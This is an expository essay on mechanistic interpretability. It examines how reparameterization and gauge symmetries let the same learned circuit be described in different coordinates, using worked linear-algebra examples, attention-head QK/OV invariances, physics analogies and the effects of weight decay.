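# Choosing among equivalent mathematical descriptions of the same learned circuit

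## Learned circuits, coordinates and what makes two descriptions equivalent

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a body of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output by studying the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. They regularly find that they can write one mechanism in several mathematical forms that all give exactly the same answers, and they disagree about whether the choice of form matters.

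### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. A list of activations is a vector, and each position in it is a unit, or neuron.

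Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries one running vector for each token from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, while an MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, a readout matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

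A circuit is the set of weights and activations in a trained network that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. Others later applied it to language models and to small networks that do arithmetic.

Working definitions of a circuit vary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a sparse part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, but some researchers use single neurons, and others use directions extracted from the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from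 a large dictionary. Anyone who draws the graph has therefore already chosen the terms in which the circuit will be described. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls neurons and heads "architectural coordinates" and features "hypotheses about variables used by the model". It requires a circuit to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions", so a different list of interventions could pick out a different circuit.

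### One calculation in two sets of coordinates

Two units are enough to show the problem. Suppose the readout weights are W = (1, 1) and some input produces the activation vector h = (2, 1). The output is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. For a general activation (a, b), it is a + b.

The matrix D with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) replaces the first number in a vector with the sum of both and leaves the second alone, so Dh = (3, 1). D is invertible, which means that another matrix undoes it. That matrix, D⁻¹, has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and subtracts the second number from the first. To give the same output from the new activations, the readout has to undo D before applying W, so it becomes WD⁻¹ = (1, 0). The output is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.

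The same holds for any activation (a, b). It becomes (a + b, b), the new readout picks out the first number, and the output is a + b as before. Cain (2026) states the general rule in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. For any invertible D, applying the new readout WD⁻¹ to the new activation Dh gives WD⁻¹Dh, which equals Wh.

The plain-English description has changed, though. The output used both units equally before, and now it uses only the first. Both descriptions are correct about the numbers they refer to, but each depends on a basis, the set of axes that defines a vector's coordinates.

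### Three grades of equivalence

The word "equivalent" covers three different situations in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Re-description doesn't change the network. An analyst can keep the original weights and the original activation (2, 1) but introduce new variables p = a + b and q = b. "The output is a + b" and "the output is p" then describe the same computation. Elhage and colleagues give a less trivial example. The standard account of an attention layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix. They rewrote this as a sum with a separate term for each head. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the sum makes it clear that the heads act independently, while the standard form runs faster.

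Reparameterization changes the weights. For example, an engineer overwrites the readout with (1, 0) and alters the preceding layer so that it delivers (3, 1) where it used to deliver (2, 1). The stored weights and the activations at that point change, but the output stays the same for every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) treats this as the strictest kind of symmetry a network's weights can have, as distinct from looser kinds that preserve only the training loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) or only the outputs on some of the data. Its simplest example is swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses such changes to build networks with the same input-output map but different internal representations, then looks for computational differences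 between them.

The architecture limits which changes count as reparameterizations. The matrix D works if the preceding layer is purely linear. Suppose instead that this layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and that for some input the ReLU receives (2, −1). It outputs (2, 0), and the readout (1, 1) gives 2. Building D into the earlier weights gives (1, −1) before the ReLU and (1, 0) after it, and the new readout gives 1. The function has changed, so this is not a reparameterization. Swapping units still works, and so does multiplying a unit by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. A basis that the architecture or the training singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no ReLU of its own, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without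 changing the model's behaviour.

Behavioural match is much weaker. Suppose an analyst proposes that the output is 1.5 times the first unit. This rule correctly gives 3 for (2, 1) and 6 for (4, 2), and it will pass every test if all the test inputs make the first unit twice the second. But on an input that produces (1, 1), the network outputs 2 and the rule gives 1.5.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that a given body of evidence cannot distinguish. The size of the class depends on what the investigator can do to the model. They apply this to the usual evidence for a circuit, which is that the model's behaviour changes when researchers ablate the circuit (switch it off). This shows that the particular ablation has an effect on the prompts tested, but does not yet establish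 that the mechanism is in that circuit and nowhere else.

An argument that is sound for one grade of equivalence can fail for another. Re-descriptions refer to the same object, so every experiment on them must give the same result. This argument fails for reparameterizations, since setting the second unit to zero in both versions of the example gives different results.

| | Original weights | After reparameterization |
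|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Readout | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Plain account | uses both units | uses the first unit only |
| Output with the second unit set to zero | 2 | 3 |

Changing the description avoids the discrepancy only if the analyst translates the experiment along with the variables. Zeroing the original second unit means setting b = 0, which changes q to 0 and lowers p from 3 to 2. Zeroing q while holding p at 3 is a different experiment, because it produces the activation (3, 0) in the original units.

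When two descriptions differ only by a reparameterization, their outputs agree, so one can replace the other, at least where only the outputs matter. If the descriptions have only been shown to match in behaviour, this substitution is sound on the tested inputs but is a guess beyond them.

### Gauge freedom

Physicists have dealt with this kind of freedom in choosing a description since the nineteenth century. An early example is electric potential, or voltage. James Clerk Maxwell discussed an experiment in which an experimenter charges and discharges the outside of a hollow metal vessel. The potential of everything inside rises and falls by the same amount, but nothing else happens to the contents. Only differences in potential have effects, so one can add the same constant to every potential without changing the physical situation described.

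The magnetic vector potential, usually written A, has far more freedom. It assigns an arrow to each point, and physicists calculate the magnetic field from how the arrows vary from point to point, using an operation called the curl. On a flat sheet with coordinates x and y, each arrow has two components. The strength of the field through the sheet is the rate at which the y-component grows in the x-direction, minus the rate at which the x-component grows in the y-direction.

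For the potential A = (0, x), the first rate is 1 and the second is 0, so the field has strength 1 everywhere. For A′ = (−y, 0), the first rate is 0 and the second is −1, so the field again has strength 1 everywhere. The two potentials give the same field across the whole sheet, even though they are equal only at the origin.

The difference between them, (−y, −x), is the gradient of the function f = −xy, which means it lists the function's slopes in the two directions. The curl of a gradient is always zero, so adding the gradient of any function to A does not change the field, as the university reference HyperPhysics states in *Magnetic Vector Potential*. On a hillside, for example, the rises and falls along any closed walk add up to zero because the walker ends at the starting height. The curl measures this total for a very small closed walk, so it is also zero.

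This freedom to change the description without changing anything observable is called gauge freedom. The term comes from Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 proposed a theory in which one had to choose a measuring scale, or gauge, at each point of space and time. The theory failed, but physicists kept the term. A quantity that takes the same value under every allowed change, like the magnetic field here, is an invariant. Fixing the gauge means adopting a rule that picks one description from each equivalent set. Mathematicians call the chosen description a canonical form.

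The meaning of gauge freedom is less settled than textbooks suggest. Berghofer, François and colleagues (2021), in *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches*, quote Eugene Wigner's comparison with a ghost. If the equations of physics included a ghost's location, they would have to stay the same wherever the ghost went. Philosophers fall into three camps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025). Some think the potential describes a real feature of the world, some regard it as a surplus part of the theory, and others see it as scaffolding that can be removed when the theory is finished.

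An effect that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted in 1959 is a problem for the scaffolding camp. When charged particles pass a shielded magnetic coil through a region where the field is zero, the pattern they form on a screen still shifts with the current in the coil. The local field therefore leaves out an invariant needed to explain the shift. The potential's total around a loop enclosing the coil tracks the shift and is also the same in every gauge, up to a whole number of turns of the particle's quantum phase in the general case.

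van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, carried the idea over to language models. By his count GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, has about 1.5 million independent directions in which one can move the weights and leave the output exactly as it was. That is 1.3 per cent of the total.

The analogy is mathematically sound, but activations can be measured in a way that the vector potential cannot. No instrument measures the vector potential at a point, and two gauge-related potentials are usually regarded as descriptions of the same physical state. Anyone who has a network's weights, however, can print the activation of its second unit, and two gauge-related networks have different weights. The physicist's argument that undetectable differences are not real therefore depends on which experiments count. It holds if only inputs and outputs count, but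 fails if setting a unit to zero also counts, because the table above shows that this can distinguish the networks.

### Invariants, metrics and canonical forms in a network

What counts as invariant depends on which changes are allowed. The mildest interesting changes are rotations, which turn every vector by the same angle and preserve all lengths and the angles between vectors. Rotating the example by 45 degrees changes the activation to roughly (0.71, 2.12) and the readout to roughly (0, 1.41), and the output is still 3. But the readout now uses one unit instead of two, so claims about individual units are not invariant even under rotation.

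General invertible matrices also change lengths and angles. D increases the length of h from 2.24 to 3.16. It maps the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Interpretability researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For this pair, it rises from 0 to 0.71, although the network's output stays the same.

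A metric is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. School geometry uses one fixed metric. Cain shows that measuring angles in the ordinary way after applying D gives the same result as using the metric G = DᵀD before applying D, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. In the example, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Reporting a cosine similarity therefore involves choosing a metric, though people usually don't notice that they are making this choice.

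Cain also tried this on trained networks. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, he inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse into the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier, a matrix that stretched some directions twenty times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37 per cent of the activations. The models were small and Cain chose the distortions himself, so these results show that such changes can happen, but not how much two naturally trained networks would differ.

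One remedy is to report only invariants. Another is to adopt a canonical form, for which Cain proposes whitening. Whitening rescales the activations until they spread equally in all directions. This fixes the metric but not the axes, because the activations remain equally spread after any rotation. An analyst who wants to discuss single units therefore needs another rule for choosing the axes.

Wallace (2024), in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing*, argues that in physics a description within a specific gauge is itself gauge-invariant, so the worry that fixing a gauge brings back an arbitrary choice is misguided. The two-unit example supports the same view of canonical forms on a small scale. If only rotations are allowed and the rule is to turn the axes until the readout lies along the positive first axis, the readout becomes (1.41, 0). The number 1.41 is the length of W, which every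 rotation preserves, so anyone who follows the rule gets the same readout whatever frame they start from.

### What could hang on the choice

The choice between two exactly equivalent descriptions should not affect conclusions about the model's function. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, holds that a statistic interpreted as a property of that function must come out the same under every reparameterization the architecture permits. But people also want to edit a particular set of weights, predict what a model will do on untried inputs, or check it for hidden dangers, and the function may not be all they need to know for these purposes.

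There are five competing views on equivalent descriptions of a circuit. The first is that only what all the descriptions share is real, so a claim about single units or angles is about the analyst's coordinates until someone shows that it holds under every allowed change of description. The second is that training and architecture favour one description. The Anthropic study *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that the stream's axes should be arbitrary in theory but are not in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting weights during training. The third is that equivalent descriptions are tools with different uses. Elhage and colleagues, for example, expected the form that is easiest to understand to differ from the form that takes the least computation. The fourth is that rival accounts of a circuit are often different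 hypotheses that experiments can separate. Its test case is a family of small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group, for instance to combine the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The fifth is that current tests admit too many descriptions, so a researcher whose account passes them has little reason to think that no other account would.

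## The view that only what all equivalent descriptions share is real

A reparameterization changes the choice of coordinates but not what the network computes. If it turns a true claim about the network into a false one, the claim must have been about the coordinates. On the first view, an analyst who wants to learn about the model should set aside every such claim.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a strict version of this view. It holds that if a function-preserving reparameterization changes a quantity computed from the activations, that quantity belongs to the parameterization and not to the model. As in physics, the argument depends on what one chooses to count as observable. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai, 2024) makes that choice explicit, treating the function a model computes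 as the observable and the redundancy in its parameters as gauge symmetry.

### The two products inside an attention head

Attention heads are the best example for this view, because the freedom there is both large and exact. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector x of one token by a matrix Q to get a query, and the vector y of another token by a matrix K to get a key. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates:

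(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y

Q and K affect the score only through QᵀK, the QK product. For any invertible matrix M of the right size, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK gives the product QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK. The two matrices in the middle cancel, which leaves QᵀK.

The matrix D from the two-unit example can serve as M. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the second coordinate contributes more of it. With D inserted, the query becomes (3, 1) and the key becomes (1, 2). The score is still 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, but now the first coordinate contributes more. Since the head computes the same score either way, its computation does not determine which coordinate matters more.

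The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix V to get a value, averages the values using these weights, and multiplies the result by a matrix O to return it to the residual stream. A token with vector y and attention weight w therefore contributes wOVy. For any invertible matrix N, replacing V with N⁻¹V and O with ON leaves this contribution unchanged, because ONN⁻¹V = OV. N cancels because w is a single number and nothing nonlinear happens between V and O. The QK product determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV product determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues built their account of attention heads on these two products.

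The training loss is also the same for all the equivalent versions. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that the loss depends on the query and key weights only through their product, and derives from this an exact matrix equation relating the two gradients. The loss is flat along every redundant direction, so its gradient, or list of slopes, has no component in those directions. Any preference for particular coordinates must come from elsewhere, such as the starting weights or the algorithm that turns gradients into updates.

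### The full symmetry group

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that for a single attention layer, only these changes and reordering the heads preserve the function. They first showed that heads cannot cancel one another if their QK products are all different, so if the layer's output is zero for every input, every OV product must be zero. Two layers with the same function therefore contain the same pairs of QK and OV products, perhaps in a different order. The last step uses the standard fact that an invertible matrix converts one factorization of a product into another when both have the highest rank the head size allows.

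The proof assumes that the QK products are distinct. Two heads with the same QK product would have identical attention weights, so only the sum of their OV products would affect the output. Randomly chosen weights practically always satisfy the conditions.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, cover the main transformer families. For models with standard attention, and leaving aside degenerate weights, they prove that the symmetry group of a layer is

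(GL(k)ʰ × GL(v)ʰ) ⋊ Sₕ

Here h is the number of heads, k the number of coordinates in a query or key, and v the number in a value. GL(k) is the set of all invertible k × k matrices, and Sₕ is the set of all orderings of the heads. One can choose an invertible matrix for each head's queries and keys, choose another for its values and outputs, and reorder the heads.

LLaMA, Qwen and many other models have a smaller group because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE pairs up the coordinates of each query and key and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. The inserted matrix must now commute with these rotations, which means that applying them in either order gives the same result. In each two-dimensional plane, only rotation and uniform scaling commute with them. The companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle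 Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), reports that this reduces the query-key freedom from k² to k dimensions per head.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) searches among equivalent coordinates for ones that suit low-precision storage. It considers only the turns and finds too few of them to be useful, so it relies on the value-output freedom instead. That freedom is smaller in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values and must therefore share one value-output rotation.

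For a head of size 64, the freedom is as follows.

| Part of the head | Permitted change | What stays fixed | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | any invertible matrix | the QK product | 4,096 |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | a turn and a stretch in each of 32 planes | one QK product for each distance between tokens | 64 |
| Values and outputs | any invertible matrix | the OV product | 4,096 |

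Wang and Wang report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. With 12 layers of 12 heads, each of size 64, the total is 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, or about 1.1 per cent of the parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has the same number and size of heads. Adding the 294,528 independent rotations of its 768-dimensional residual stream gives 1,474,176, which is close to van Nierop's figure of 1.5 million. With RoPE, the heads would contribute only 599,040 redundant dimensions.

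They also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group left the outputs unchanged up to rounding error, while transformations from outside it produced large errors. The first result directly confirms that transformations in the group preserve the outputs. The second is weaker evidence that the group contains every such transformation. That claim depends on the proof, because untested transformations outside the group might also preserve the outputs.

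Two networks can look more different than they are because their coordinates differ. If an engineer trains two networks separately and averages their weights, the result usually performs badly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* first aligns the networks using permutations, rotations and general invertible matrices, then finds straight paths between independently trained GPT-2 models along which the loss rises little or not at all. Part of the apparent difference between the models was therefore a difference in coordinates. However, a low-loss path doesn't show that the two models compute the same function.

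### Coordinate-free interpretability

If the view is right, interpretability needs methods that give the same result in every permitted coordinate system. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify what mathematical object they extract from the activations, how they extract it, what they claim about it, and which changes they count as mere changes of description. Those changes must include every one that makes no difference under the architecture, but researchers may include others.

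Two identical lists of numbers can transform differently when the coordinates change if they represent different kinds of object. A linear probe is a list whose dot product with an activation estimates some property, such as whether a sentence is true. A steering vector is a list that an analyst adds to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Suppose both are (1, 1). After applying D, the probe must become (1, 0) to give the same readings as before, but the steering vector becomes (2, 1). The two lists therefore point the same way only in the original coordinates, but adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading by 2 in both coordinate systems.

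The same reparameterization can matter in one part of the network and not in another. Inserting M into a head doesn't change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles measured there. But doubling every query and halving every key leaves every attention score the same, so a query's length means nothing by itself. A general M also changes the angles between queries.

Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding some of the stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Under this rule, two versions of a model that compute the same function can discard different tokens. The researchers object that the geometry KeyDiff's developers use to explain it isn't an invariant of the computation, though they don't dispute that the method works well in practice.

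Experiments can also be coordinate-free. Removing a whole head means setting its OV product to zero, which has the same effect in every version of the network. The effect of setting one coordinate of a query to zero depends on the version, for the same reason that zeroing a unit gave different results in the two-unit example.

Allowing too many changes is risky because each extra change leaves fewer invariants. For example, with two inputs and two units, an invertible matrix can map any two independent activation vectors to any other independent pair, so a comparison that ignores all invertible linear changes would treat all such networks as identical. Yao and colleagues cite a more general result by Kornblith and colleagues, which covers networks with at least as many units as sampled inputs. If arbitrary nonlinear changes were also allowed, even sparsity would be uninformative, since some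 choice of coordinates would make any layer look sparse. The usefulness of the view therefore depends on which changes it permits, and nonlinearities such as ReLU reduce their number.

### A transformer written in invariants

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose removing the redundancy from the network itself. They would replace the token vectors with a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens, which stays the same when the residual stream is rotated. They would also replace the separate weight matrices with the QK and OV products, and restrict training updates to directions that change the function the network computes.

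Replacing Q and K with their product re-describes an existing head exactly, but computing attention scores only from dot products between token vectors gives a new architecture that may compute different functions. François and Ravera present this architecture as a prototype and report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether it would train faster or be easier to interpret.

They also understate the query-key freedom. They multiply Q and K by the same matrix, which preserves dot products only if that matrix is a rotation or a reflection. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix M and the other by the inverse transpose of M also preserves them.

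An invariant can take more numbers to store than the redundant description it replaces. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and heads of size 64, Q and K together contain 98,304 numbers. Their product contains 589,824, six times as many, but only 94,208 of these can vary independently because the product has rank at most 64, which means it responds to at most 64 independent directions. If training adjusts the large matrix freely, it will probably exceed this limit and leave the original family of models. François and Ravera suggest enforcing the limit by writing the product as two thin factors, but then one can again insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the product.

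### Non-local invariants and the Aharonov–Bohm effect

The Aharonov–Bohm experiment in physics gives another reason to hesitate before discarding the redundant variables. In the experiment, charged particles can pass a shielded coil on either side. In quantum mechanics, each route has a phase, or position in a wave's cycle, and the vector potential adds to this phase all along the route. The pattern on the screen depends on the difference between the two phases.

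Suppose the potential contributes 0.7 of a cycle along one route and 0.2 along the other. A change of gauge adds a gradient, whose total along a route depends only on the route's two ends. Both routes have the same ends, so the change adds the same amount to each. If it adds 0.4, the contributions become 1.1 and 0.6, and their difference is still 0.5.

This difference is an invariant. It belongs to the closed loop that the two routes form, rather than to either route or any point in space, and it is proportional to the magnetic flux through the coil inside the loop. A physicist who accepts only invariants as real must say either that the field in the coil affects particles that never enter it, or that some basic physical quantities belong to whole loops. The potential lets a physicist explain the phase step by step, with each stretch of the route adding its share, but the size of each share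 depends on an arbitrary choice.

The QK product is similar on a small scale, because it is a property of Q and K together. An account in terms of the product leaves out the queries and keys, which the computer actually calculates. This omission matters little within one head, where a single matrix multiplication gives the invariant. It would matter more for a circuit that spans several layers, if its only invariants were properties of the whole circuit.

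### Formal equivalence and sameness of meaning

According to the first view, if a mathematical transformation connects two descriptions, they have the same content. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether this inference is valid.

Teitel (2021), in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, doubts that formal results alone can justify calling two descriptions equivalent. Two sentences that differ only in font normally mean the same thing, but a community could adopt the convention that a certain font negates anything written in it. People can in principle use any symbols to represent almost anything, so a mapping between two sets of symbols can't show that they mean the same thing without further facts about how people use them.

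North takes a more moderate position in *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence*. She accepts that we can stipulate any content for any formalism, and concludes that formal equivalence isn't enough to make two theories fully equivalent. But she argues that the right kind of formal equivalence is necessary. She also separates the question of whether two descriptions represent the same things from the question of which one represents them better.

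Teitel's doubt has little force against the claim that two sets of weights compute the same function, because the computer's operations determine what the numbers do. It has more when an analyst describes the mechanism in words, because no theorem about matrix products can establish that a direction represents truthfulness.

A further dispute concerns what to do with surplus structure. Dewar's *Sophistication about Symmetries* contrasts two strategies. Reduction rewrites the theory using only invariants. Sophistication keeps the original variables but treats symmetry-related versions as isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. For an attention head, reduction means working with the QK product, while sophistication means keeping Q and K and treating every pair (MQ, (M⁻¹)ᵀK) as the same head.

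Bradley and Weatherall (2025, *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*) deny that this distinction has any physical or philosophical importance. Martens and Read (2020, *Sophistry about symmetries?*) consider sophistication underdeveloped. For networks, the distinction matters at least in practice, because the two strategies require different amounts of storage.

March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, suggest that a theory counts as reduced only relative to another theory and a stated set of symmetries. This caution is useful for the QK product, which is invariant under changes inside the head but has entries that still depend on the axes of the residual stream.

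### Are invariants enough to describe a mechanism?

A practical objection is that invariants are hard to name and interpret. People can at least label a single unit or direction, but a QK product with 589,824 entries doesn't explain anything by itself. The reply is that analysts don't need to read the entries one by one. They can multiply the product by one token's vector on each side to get the attention score for that pair, and so list which words attend to which. This is easiest in the first layer, where each vector still stands for one token. In later layers the vectors combine information from many tokens, so analysts need another way to say what each vector represents.

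In *What is the value in an intrinsic formalism?*, March gives a reason to think that a good choice of invariants makes interpretation easier. If physicists treat the potential as an equivalence class, the set of all potentials that differ only by a change of gauge, they must check whether each expression they write depends on which member they picked. A formalism without such classes doesn't require this check, because any well-formed expression in it is meaningful. Likewise, changes of coordinates inside the head don't affect anything an analyst calculates from the QK product, but the analyst must check each statement about Q or K separately.

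A deeper objection is that a mechanism is more than an input-output function. One program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another can calculate 100 × 101 ÷ 2. They get the same answer by different methods, and interpretability researchers want to know which method a network uses. If only the function were real, there would be no fact about which method that is.

The view can still distinguish networks that reach the same outputs through unrelated intermediate results. Yao and colleagues treat a reparameterization as a change of description at some point in the network only if one fixed transformation converts the old activations there into the new ones for every input. An attention layer's function can also reveal much of its mechanism. Tran and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their theorem, the function determines where each head attends and what it copies,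 leaving open only the order of the heads and the coordinates inside them.

This reply is weaker for a whole network than for a single layer. If no later layer uses a head's output, the head's QK product can be anything without changing the network's function. Tran and colleagues also leave open the full symmetry group of a transformer block, where ReLU and layer normalization (which rescales each token's vector) add more symmetries.

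Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the queries in that network have definite lengths and angles even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but they classify such measurements as facts about those weights and the procedure that produced them. A more general claim requires showing that the same geometry appears across random seeds and training runs, which they find researchers rarely do.

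## The view that training and architecture favour one description

Counting every change of weights that preserves a network's function can exaggerate how much of its description is arbitrary. Most of the redundancy that Wang and Wang counted is inside attention heads. MLPs have much less of it, and training favours some equivalent weights over others. On this view, a trained network either comes with preferred coordinates or has coordinates that a sensible rule can pick out, and an analyst who uses them is describing the network itself.

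### What the nonlinear functions allow

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change because it has no negative entry, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so an engineer cannot absorb a rotation into the weights on either side of a ReLU without changing what the network computes.

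An invertible matrix can pass through a ReLU only if it reorders the units and multiplies each one by a positive number. To see why, suppose that applying an invertible matrix A before the ReLU has the same effect as applying some matrix B after it, so that ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. When all the entries of x are negative, the right side is zero, so Ax can have no positive entry. This holds for every such x only if A has no negative entries. A row of A also cannot have two positive entries. If it did, and one of the matching entries of x were positive and the other slightly negative, the left side would vary with the negative entry but the right side would not. Since A is invertible, each row must then have exactly one positive entry, each in a different column.

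Many current models use a smoother function called SiLU. Doubling its input does not double its output, so rescaling that input fails too. These models usually also multiply SiLU's output, entry by entry, by a second list of numbers that comes directly from a weight matrix. One can still rescale the second list, but *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that neither SiLU nor the entry-by-entry multiplication allows a rotation.

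Normalization constrains the choice of description less. RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the vector before or after this step gives the same result. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. Unequal gains would make the order matter, but an analyst can move them into the weight matrices that multiply the result. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that keep this direction fixed can be applied before or after with the same result. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, this restriction removes only 767 of the 294,528 independent rotations.

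*Contravariance Theory* (2026) divides the transformer in the same way. It treats the axes of an MLP as privileged, but not the raw axes of queries, keys, values or the residual stream.

Training could ignore an axis that the architecture singles out. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this with activation functions whose special directions can be rotated away from the ordinary coordinate axes. The learned activations lined up with the rotated directions, so the alignment came from the activation function rather than the ordinary axes. The paper also lists other components that might favour a basis, including the initial weights, normalization, optimizer and output layer.

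### What weight decay removes

Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls all the weights towards zero. In its textbook form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Equivalent sets of weights can have different penalties, so training can favour some of them over others.

If the factors are single numbers, 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 give the same product. The squares of the factors add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second, which is the smallest possible total for that product. Weight decay therefore evens out the two factors.

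For matrices, take the value and output matrices V and O of an attention head. Inserting an invertible matrix N between them leaves OV unchanged, as before, but the sum of squared entries becomes

‖ON‖² + ‖N⁻¹V‖² = tr(OᵀO S) + tr(VVᵀ S⁻¹), where S = NNᵀ

and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. N matters only through S. If O and V have full rank, exactly one S gives the smallest penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the new factors O′ and V′ are then balanced, meaning that O′ᵀO′ = V′V′ᵀ. Two choices of N share the same S only if they differ by a rotation or a reflection, so no other freedom is left.

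For example, if the query and key matrices are both the identity, their squared entries add up to 4. Inserting the matrix D from the two-unit example raises the total to 6, while inserting a rotation keeps it at 4. Bento and Seabra prove that rotations and reflections form the largest continuous group of matrices that leaves the penalty unchanged for every weight matrix.

Weight decay has a more drastic effect on a ReLU layer. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change the function, but the penalty is smallest when the two sets of weights have equal length. Once this fixes the scale of each unit, one can only reorder the units. The table gives the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, before and after weight decay.

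| Part of the network | Exact freedom | Left at the minimum of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 ReLU units | 3,072 (rescaling), plus reordering | 0, plus reordering |
| Values and outputs of a head of size 64 | 4,096 | 2,016 |
| Queries and keys of the same head | 4,096 | 2,016 |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | 64 | 32 |
| Residual stream of size 768 with RMSNorm | 294,528 | 294,528 |

The prediction loss doesn't keep training from reaching this minimum, because it is flat along the redundant directions. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance OᵀO − VVᵀ shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of the weight decay. This exact result doesn't carry over to Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates. Rotations don't change the weight decay penalty, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes in the residual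 stream.

### Canonical forms chosen by a rule

When training does not determine the axes, an analyst can choose them by a rule. Whitening alone is not enough to fix them. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) derive the axes from how the rest of the network uses the activations, and call the result the interaction basis.

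One method computes two matrices for each layer. G averages the products of pairs of activations over a dataset, and M does the same for the slopes of the network's output with respect to those activations. The method rotates and rescales the activations until G is the identity matrix, dropping any direction in which the activations never vary. It then rotates them again until M is diagonal, drops the directions that don't affect the output, and scales the others by the size of their effect.

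In the two-unit example, the output is a + b. If the activations a and b vary independently and by the same amount, the procedure keeps one coordinate, proportional to a + b, and drops a − b because the output does not depend on it. Applying D first changes the activations to a + b and b and the readout to (1, 0), but the procedure still returns a + b.

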